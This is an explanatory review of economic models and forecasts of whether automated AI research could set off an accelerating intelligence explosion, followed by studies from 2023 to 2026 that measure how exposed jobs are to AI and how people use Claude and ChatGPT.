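Eth and Davidson gave most weight to the computer vision figure of 1.4 and then adjusted it. Better training methods, better prompting and faster ways of running a model multiply one another's benefits, which might double the return. New abilities, which efficiency measures largely miss, might double it again. Their resulting best guess was 1 to 4.

They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because all the evidence came from years when computing power was growing. That growth allowed more experiments, and it may also have let researchers make the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware. Each adjustment is a judgment, and halving 1.4 is enough to change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

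Training new models could also slow progress, since it can take months. Eth and Davidson argued that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to prevent it.

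In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) gave about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. They raised this to 75 percent if AI also designs the chips and to 90 percent if AI and robots build them too, because the returns from the separate feedback loops add up.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. They simulated many combinations of three inputs: how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, the return to research, and how far software can improve. Their central value for the return to research was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

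Automated research could fit three years of progress into one year even with a return below 1, if the initial speed-up were large enough. For a simplified calculation, suppose progress means software efficiency alone and efficiency now doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, so that three years of progress is six doublings. To fit them into one year, research must start out 2.3 times as fast as today if the return is 1.2, 7 times as fast if it is 0.7, and 140 times as fast if it is 0.4.

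The limits of software are the most speculative input. Davidson estimated them by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In reply to a comment, he agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, which would make very large explosions more likely.

### Judged speed-ups in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In the supporting *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) relied mostly on their own judgment. They defined four milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next with no increase in training compute. They then estimated how much AI at each milestone would speed up the work.

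| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Years to next milestone, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5× | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25× | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250× | 95 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000× | n/a |

If the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 times, for example, 19 years of human work takes about four months. The 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

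Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of a 25-fold speed-up drew on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that research would go 60 percent as fast with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for researchers at the frontier. From that, they estimated that a staff working 30 times faster on the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast.

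They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the company's best. They got the 2.5 by asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then cut the total roughly in half, to 26, to account for the lack of diversity among AI copies. Another method, multiplying separate guesses about each benefit of AI researchers, gave 417, but they set that aside because it "feels too high."

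The human-only times are just as uncertain. The 19-year estimate is based on the assumption that people would need five years to get from AI that matches a company's median researcher to AI that matches its best. If they needed ten, the estimate would be 60 years.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to do otherwise. That month they also replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

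### When experiments are the bottleneck

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers said the main constraint on progress was the time it takes to run experiments. One said that a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments, so adding a large number of AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

In economic terms, the question is whether the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and research labor is below 1. According to Davidson's Forethought paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research but pointed to US manufacturing, where σ between labor and capital is about 0.7. With that value and equal weights on compute and labor, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress only five times as fast. Davidson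 put the limit at about thirtyfold if σ is 0.83.

The history of AI research is evidence against a very low σ. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and if σ were low, a shortage of one or the other should have severely slowed progress by now. Davidson accepted this as a reason to think σ is above 0.83. But he found the argument weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, since the cost of those has kept rising.

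### Two estimates with opposite results

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ from data on AI companies. In their model, the constant-elasticity formula combines compute for experiments, K, and research labor, L, into research effort R, with weights a and 1−a. Research labor is

L = H + AC/c

H is the number of human researchers, C is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c/A is the compute each AI researcher needs, so better software (a higher A) means more AI researchers. R goes into the usual ideas production function, and everything except A stays fixed.

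| σ between compute and labor | Condition for an explosion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort |
| Exactly 1 | (1−a) × λ/β > 1 | Doubling labor less than doubles research effort |
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 | Labor can take the place of compute |

A β below zero would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In their model, a σ below 1 therefore nearly rules out a software intelligence explosion.

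That conclusion changes if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson expected. If every doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, the condition is λ/β > 1 whatever the value of σ. But if experiments must stay nearly as large as the latest model, efficiency gains make both the model and the experiments more powerful without increasing the number of experiments the same chips can run.

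Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated two versions, one with raw compute and one with the number of near-frontier experiments. For raw compute, a company that minimizes its costs will follow

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This version gave a σ of 2.58, so labor could easily take the place of compute.

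The other version measures experiments by research compute divided by the compute used for training, T. This adds a term:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ was now −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

The results differ because compute got much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This growing share looks like substitution of compute for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but like dependence on experiments if experiments were getting more expensive.

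The estimate of −0.10 is weak evidence, however, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They set K at one-third of T for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the regression is meant to estimate how companies trade experiments against labor.

It also puts T on both sides of the equation. The left side becomes ln T − ln H − ln 3, and the ln T on the right automatically accounts for the ln T on the left, so relative wages can explain only the number of employees. The −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 0.1 percent more employees when relative wages were 1 percent higher. It contains no information about how research compute responded to prices. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that this estimate "could be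 badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

The estimate of 2.58 uses the same imputed figures, so it measures how training compute per employee moved with prices. Companies may have bought more chips because larger models worked better, rather than because chips had become cheap relative to staff. The estimate fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. With σ at 0.89, acceleration in the model eventually stops, but with equal weights and λ at 1, progress could still become about 300 times as fast before compute limited further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

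### The case for experiments

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI then argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that better statistical analysis of the existing data would add little. They made new estimates using the number of papers on language processing as the measure of research effort, and their central estimate of the return for language models was above 1. But this measure misses research from other fields that language models also use, such as a design feature of the Transformer that came largely from computer vision.

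They also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's compute and staff. In continuous annual rates, its compute grew 1.3, its staff 0.85 and the efficiency of language model training 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, this gives

λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

If σ is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, only labor's one-third weight counts, so the number to compare with 1 is about 0.32. The same correction would bring all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. But the calculation leaves out researchers outside OpenAI, whose numbers and compute probably grew more slowly, so the true return may be higher.

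The equation itself may also fail at such speeds. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that enough of them could finish years of research in minutes. Trammell (2026) addresses this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much of past software progress came from better data. They didn't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because few organizations can afford tests at frontier scale.

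In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed data from randomizing labor and compute budgets as ideal but expensive to collect. As cheaper alternatives, they suggested varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) notes that it is very difficult to measure accurately how much AI helps researchers, and the self-reported gains it cites, of about twofold and fourfold, came with strong warnings.

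One experiment has since tested directly whether more thinking can make up for limited compute. *TasteVal* (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 5.0 carry out research tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The more tokens it produced, the higher its "compute multiplier," a measure of how much its research choices achieve with a given amount of compute. The experiment doesn't estimate σ or show whether thinking could also replace experiments at the scale of a frontier training run.

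## Models of AI improving AI, 2026

Between April and October 2026, economists published three models of AI improving AI. In all three, the return to software research, λ/β, is about 1, the level above which fully automated research would speed itself up, but their conclusions differ. In one model, a little automation outside software is enough to cause explosive growth. In another, today's feedback loop is only slightly more than half as strong as explosive growth would require. In the latest, simulations split almost evenly between an explosion and a slowdown.

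### Software, chips and output

Most earlier estimates covered one field of research at a time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects several fields in a network. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, including some who design better chips, which can then run more researchers who write software. If this raises output, the economy can also pay for more chips.

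A simplified version shows how this works. Let effective compute E be software efficiency times chip performance per dollar times spending on chips. In each field, AI does a share f of the research tasks and people do the rest. With σ = 1, research effort is

R = E^f L^(1−f)

where L is the number of human researchers. If E rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent, and the field's technology eventually improves by f × λ/β percent. That raises E again. Growth explodes if the first 1 percent leads to a further rise of more than 1 percent:

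f_s (λ/β)_s + f_h (λ/β)_h + y > 1

Here s stands for software, h for hardware, and y for the percentage rise in both output and spending on chips. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues put all the links into a matrix, and growth explodes if its largest eigenvalue is above 1. Each field still has diminishing returns, but a gain in one field supplies researchers to all of them, so the returns add up.

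The published thresholds follow from returns of 1 for software and 5 for chips, with the chip figure taken from Bloom and colleagues' data. For the whole economy, if the return in other research is one-third, ordinary capital earns a third of income, and AI also does a share f of people's work in production, then a 1 percent rise in effective compute raises output by 1.5f percent. Of that, f comes directly from AI workers and 0.5f from better technology.

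| Where AI does a share f of the work | Condition | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f > 1 | Just missed at 100% |
| Chip research | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5f > 1 | 13% |

Chips dominate these results. If their return were 2.5 instead of 5, the last three thresholds would be 40, 29 and 20 percent.

The dramatic effects of crossing a threshold can also be decades away. Suppose AI did 25 percent of chip research and nothing else, with λ = 1, a fixed staff and chips initially improving 35 percent a year. Chip performance would take 57 years to become infinite.

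The simulation by Davidson and colleagues is much faster. It reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and the other sectors are 5 percent automated. Software contributes 1 to the condition for an explosion, chips 0.25 and output about 0.08, for a total of 1.33. By the same sum, there would still be an explosion if the return to software research were 0.7, but not if it were 0.6.

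A simplified calculation gives a similar date. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year, chips improve 35 percent a year, λ is 1 and spending on chips stays constant. If chips stopped improving, software would keep tripling every year. If only people did chip research and chips kept improving 35 percent a year, software's growth rate would double every two years but never become infinite. If AI did 5 percent of chip research, the extra feedback would produce a singularity after about seven years, or sooner if spending on chips rose.

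The table's thresholds assume σ = 1 and don't hold when there are bottlenecks. At σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers who can do 20 percent of the tasks raises research effort by only 56 percent. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, so the outcome depends on the pace of automation rather than its current level.

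### How much one more point of capability helps

Cunningham and eight colleagues, all affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, try to measure how strong the loop is now. They draw each model as a graph with arrows between things that affect one another. An arrow's strength is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength, and the strengths of separate loops add up.

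In their basic loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort, which leads to better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating, with chips and staff held fixed, if

(λ/β) × p × q > 1

Here p is the gain in capability from better algorithms, and q is the gain in research effort from one more unit of capability. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect the answer, because multiplying every model's score by ten would make p ten times as large and q a tenth as large.

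Algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and so have research staff and compute for experiments, so they set λ/β at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The index rises about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so p is 6.5. The threshold for q is then 1/6.5, or 15 percent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

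The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as productively with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56. A loop this weak can't keep progress accelerating on its own, but it can still amplify progress. Every 1 percent of growth in staff and experiments would eventually improve efficiency by about 2.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

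Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give only 4 percent per point. They also note that labor is only one part of research. If labor accounts for a third of research and compute for the rest, even a fourfold gain in labor adds 3 percent per point.

But the 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 percent per point, already above the threshold. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that AI has become much more useful to researchers.

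The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate it is compared with, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table repeats the calculation with four of these estimates, assuming that research inputs still triple every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per point |
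|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would be enough. But that estimate is from 2026, when research inputs may have been growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate q without asking engineers how productive they feel. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers measures how much those researchers add at the margin. Multiplying this share by the value of a point of capability, measured in extra AI researchers, gives q. Based on older data, a point is worth as much as having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Even at 30 percent, the company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 15 percent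 the entire budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, which is one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe their model's calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to research progress the model's most uncertain part, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

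### Progress that stays narrow or runs out

Most models use a single number for both AI's ability to do research and its ability to do everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate a *narrow* capability for improving algorithms from a *broad* capability that raises economic output. Only the narrow one has to feed back into research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere rises slowly, for example because good training data for other work is scarce.

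They expect a narrow acceleration first, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. It might stay there, or it might spread if AI systems optimizing for benchmarks happen to discover much better ways of learning from little data.

An acceleration can also fade because AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose training has two processes that use equal compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles it. Some processes also have low ceilings. Code that already runs a chip at 50 percent of its top speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" because the condition for acceleration can hold for a while and then fail.

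Something like this already happened in a small experiment, in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had nearly stopped finding more after spending a few thousand dollars in a single run.

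Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents that do R&D to robots that pick apples. A robot clears the apples within its reach, so adding a second robot of the same height doesn't help much. The forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, estimates from "a very loose reading of the evidence" that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about a month of professional effort before they needed a stronger model or better supporting software.

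On this view, each new model generation brings a one-time jump. If a generation arrived every three months and each added another month's worth of work, every problem would get four extra months of effort a year. Progress would be faster, but it would accelerate only if the jumps got larger or came more often.

A fixed supply of training compute could also stop an acceleration. A 2025 study by Gundlach and others found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale pretraining but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some of the gains work only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case, with A as algorithmic efficiency and T as training compute:

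capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company gets more chips. If T is 100, capability can't exceed 10,000. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. An AI told to make the most of a fixed number of chips might find different algorithms.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop as a whole. Tadepalli instead builds research up from individual tasks and asks whether AI is improving fast enough in two respects. *Capability* is the share m of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. Both improve with technology:

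1 − m = A^(−μ) and X = c Z A^η

X is the amount of AI labor, measured in human researchers, Z is the fixed stock of chips and c is a constant. The exponents μ and η set how fast capability and efficiency improve as A rises. People and AI combine with σ below 1, so total research effort R has two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X and R ≤ L (1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61 and 90 percent of tasks automated, an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research effort 366-fold. But if compute supports only ten AI researchers per human, effort can rise at most elevenfold. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit research, and if only capability improves, the number of AI researchers never grows and the same compute has to cover more tasks.

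The lower ceiling eventually decides the outcome, so an explosion needs both

ηλ/β > 1 and μλ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The left side of each condition is a return to research, measured by the supply of AI labor in the efficiency condition and by the ceiling set by human tasks in the capability condition. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible because the share of tasks left to humans can shrink fast enough.

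The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli averages four estimates and gives half the weight to the one based on the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can afford.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly growth (log) | Weight | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
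| Compute for pretraining language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Gains in training that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |

Dividing the average of 0.92 by 0.86, the log growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories, gives a return of 1.07. Counting compute for experiments as a research input raises the denominator to 1.15 and lowers the return to 0.80, so the central estimate is above 1 only because it leaves out that compute.

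There is no complete list of AI research tasks against which to measure capability, so Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He then estimates how much research work lies in longer tasks. In METR's data on human completion times, the share of work in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31), so each time the length of tasks AI can do doubles, AI can automate about 60 percent of the remaining work.

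He attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to software, since an explosion would have to happen without extra chips. The return for capability is then

1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

where 1.93 is the yearly log growth in task length and 0.39 is 1 − σ.

This number is sensitive to two assumptions. The exponent of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that took people longer than four hours. If the fit includes every task longer than one hour, the exponent is 0.52 and the return falls to 1.4. The return falls by about the same amount if σ is zero instead. Either change alone leaves the condition satisfied, but both together lower the return to 0.5, which does not satisfy it.

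To allow for all of this, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Capability alone was fast enough in 37 percent of the simulations, efficiency alone in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The 49 percent is the share of input combinations that lead to an explosion, and Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability of one. The combinations span the published evidence on past progress.

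The more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

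The model separates capability from efficiency. If AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this as an efficiency gain on a task that AI could already do. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which is central to *AI 2027*. The model is also unsuited to a world in which AI does all research.

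### The time between generations

In all three models, progress is continuous, so each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In reality, a company has to design and train a new AI model first. Ord calls the length of one feedback loop the *generation time* and shows that a singularity depends on it.

If A starts at 2 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after half a time unit. If A can change only once per time unit, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in four steps. This is faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any finite number of steps.

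A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a hundred generations take about 5.2 years and a thousand take about 7.5. The total time grows without limit, so there is never a singularity.

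Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. Changing the software around a model takes seconds, but pretraining takes months, and a new chip-making technology can take decades. Ord pictures accelerating progress as AI shortens generation times, then very fast exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau.

This applies most directly to the six-year simulation. Its singularity would require the loops through chip design and manufacturing to become instantaneous, so the date is best read as marking when the model breaks down. Progress before then could still be dangerous. Ord points out that AI research at a steady ten times its former speed would produce a decade of progress every year without any explosion.

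Ord also doubts that measuring the loop's strength now can settle whether an explosion will follow. In the usual equation, any return to research above 1 leads to a singularity. If the relationship between technology and progress can take other forms, the outcome depends on its shape at every later level of technology, which nobody can observe in advance. Passing Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent threshold would be evidence for an explosion but not confirmation. They partly accept this point, since their models allow the elasticities to change and an acceleration to end.

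A related problem is that Tadepalli's model assumes AI with an infinite task length could do all research. Ord notes that AI could reach an infinite task length on METR's measure simply by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

### Why the results differ

| | Davidson and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
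|---|---|---|---|
| What can grow | Software, chip performance, output and spending on chips | Software only, in the calibration | Software only |
| How much research AI does | Set by scenario | Judged from engineers' reported productivity | Judged from the length of tasks AI can do |
| Return to software research | About 1 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Result | Explosion with modest automation outside software | Loop at about 56% of the needed strength, and rising | Explosion in 49% of simulations |

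Much of the disagreement comes from which feedback loops each model includes. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version where AI raises output or a company's revenue, which pays for more compute and data. They leave these loops out of the calibration because they would require five more elasticities and are expected to be slower. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed because an explosion might be over before many new ones arrive. With software's return this close to 1, even a small contribution from chips decides the result in Davidson and colleagues' model. An explosion might therefore still happen within ten years even if it can't happen within one.

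Both estimates of the return are about 1, partly by coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues divide a log growth rate of 1.10 for training efficiency by 1.10 for staff and experiments. Tadepalli divides 0.92, based mainly on the cost of running models, by 0.86 for staff alone. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency figure by the other paper's figure for research inputs gives 0.84, which is clearly below the threshold, and the opposite combination gives 1.28, which is clearly above it.

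Cunningham and colleagues' result is also about the present, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process ends up if recent trends continue. A loop that today has 56 percent of the strength needed for an explosion could still lead to one later, provided each new point of capability adds more to research than the last.

The two papers are harder to reconcile on what AI has already contributed. Tadepalli's central inputs imply that software progress alone raises the ceiling set by human tasks about 19-fold a year. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain over more than a year, which is probably an overestimate. Laboratories may not yet run enough AI researchers to get near the ceiling, which would fit Tadepalli's view that efficiency is the obstacle. Alternatively, AI's ability to do longer benchmark tasks may overstate the share of real research it can take over, in which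 case the capability return of 3.45 is too high.

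## Studies of AI and work, 2023 to 2026

Labor economists face a similar gap, because AI can in theory do a much larger share of many jobs than people use it for. AI companies have done much of the research on this gap, since they can see how people use their products. METR has run experiments on programming work.

### Scoring jobs for exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains the most widely used estimates of what AI could do in each job. The team, from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, started from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Exposure is direct if a chatbot alone would be enough, and indirect if someone would first have to build software around the model.

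An occupation's score is then

score = directly exposed share + w × indirectly exposed share

where w is 0, 0.5 or 1. If two of a job's ten tasks are directly exposed and four are indirectly exposed, the job scores 20, 40 or 60 percent.

| Weight on indirect exposure, w | Average score of an occupation (human ratings) | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 3% |
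| 0.5 | 30% | 19% |
| 1 | 46% | 49% |

By the paper's best-known estimate, which uses the middle weight, 80 percent of American workers are in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in jobs with at least half exposed. Most of this exposure depends on software that nobody had built in early 2023.

The ratings of individual tasks are also noisy. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed about direct exposure on 81 percent of tasks, but each rated only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance. They agreed much better when indirect exposure also counted. The human raters were the authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and few of them had worked in the occupations they rated.

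Using newer models as raters doesn't solve the problem. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes a comparison of four models in which Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

A high score doesn't mean a job will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they didn't forecast when firms would adopt it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores still measure what a language model could do in early 2023, although much of the debate about the future of work relies on them. Acemoglu, for example, started from these scores when he estimated that AI would have a small effect on productivity.

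### What people use Claude and ChatGPT for

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since 2025. A language model sorts a sample of anonymized conversations with Claude by task, using O\*NET's task list, and estimates features such as how much the user delegated. Early reports each covered seven days of conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* switched to continuous sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produces.

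In that report, 93 percent of conversations in Claude's chat and office products produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17 percent), a document or report (15 percent) or personal guidance (11 percent). Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and nearly half on weekends.

How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. When people produce a blog post or article, the median chat has 13 rounds of conversation, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a single human prompt. Chat data therefore give a misleading picture of automation as people move to agents. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that people worked with Claude, rather than handing over the task, in 53 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52 percent in November. Among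 businesses that connect Claude to their own software, about three-quarters of use looks like automation.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of it. People who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may be because delegation helps them, or because people with secure jobs are more comfortable delegating.

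These users are far from typical workers. About 30 percent of the survey's respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Anthropic can match a conversation in the usage data to an occupation's tasks but can't tell whether the user has that occupation; for example, someone who asks Claude to check a lease may be a lawyer or a tenant.

OpenAI's main study, written with the Harvard economist David Deming, covered 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. In his newsletter forklightning, Deming explains that GPT-5 classified the messages by topic, purpose and relation to work. Work made up 47 percent of use in June 2024 and 27 percent a year later, according to Gizmodo. Work use still grew, because total use rose by more than the 74 percent needed to offset the smaller share. Writing accounted for 40 percent of work messages, and programming for 4.2 percent of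 all messages.

The low figure for programming partly reflects which accounts OpenAI counted. Its study covered only consumer plans. *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI's running data up to September 2026, also leaves out company accounts and the programming agent Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use. The missing accounts are the most relevant ones for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research.

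### Measures that disagree about the jobs at risk

Anthropic's economists used data on Claude usage to build an alternative to the 2023 scores. Their measure, *observed exposure*, is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work. Tasks where Claude only assists count for half. Observed exposure averages 22 percent in management, professional, sales and office jobs and 1 percent in all other jobs.

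*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between observed exposure and the 2023 scores across 756 occupations, so the older scores account for about 41 percent of the variation in where people use Claude. Slow adoption explains part of the rest. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use.

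Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI in *AI exposure alarming in name shaky in substance* (2026). Two draw on records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use expert judgments about job skills, a language model's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok found that the measures differ most for the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A week later, *How exposed is your job to AI?* (2026) showed that they give similar results for hairdressers and dancers.

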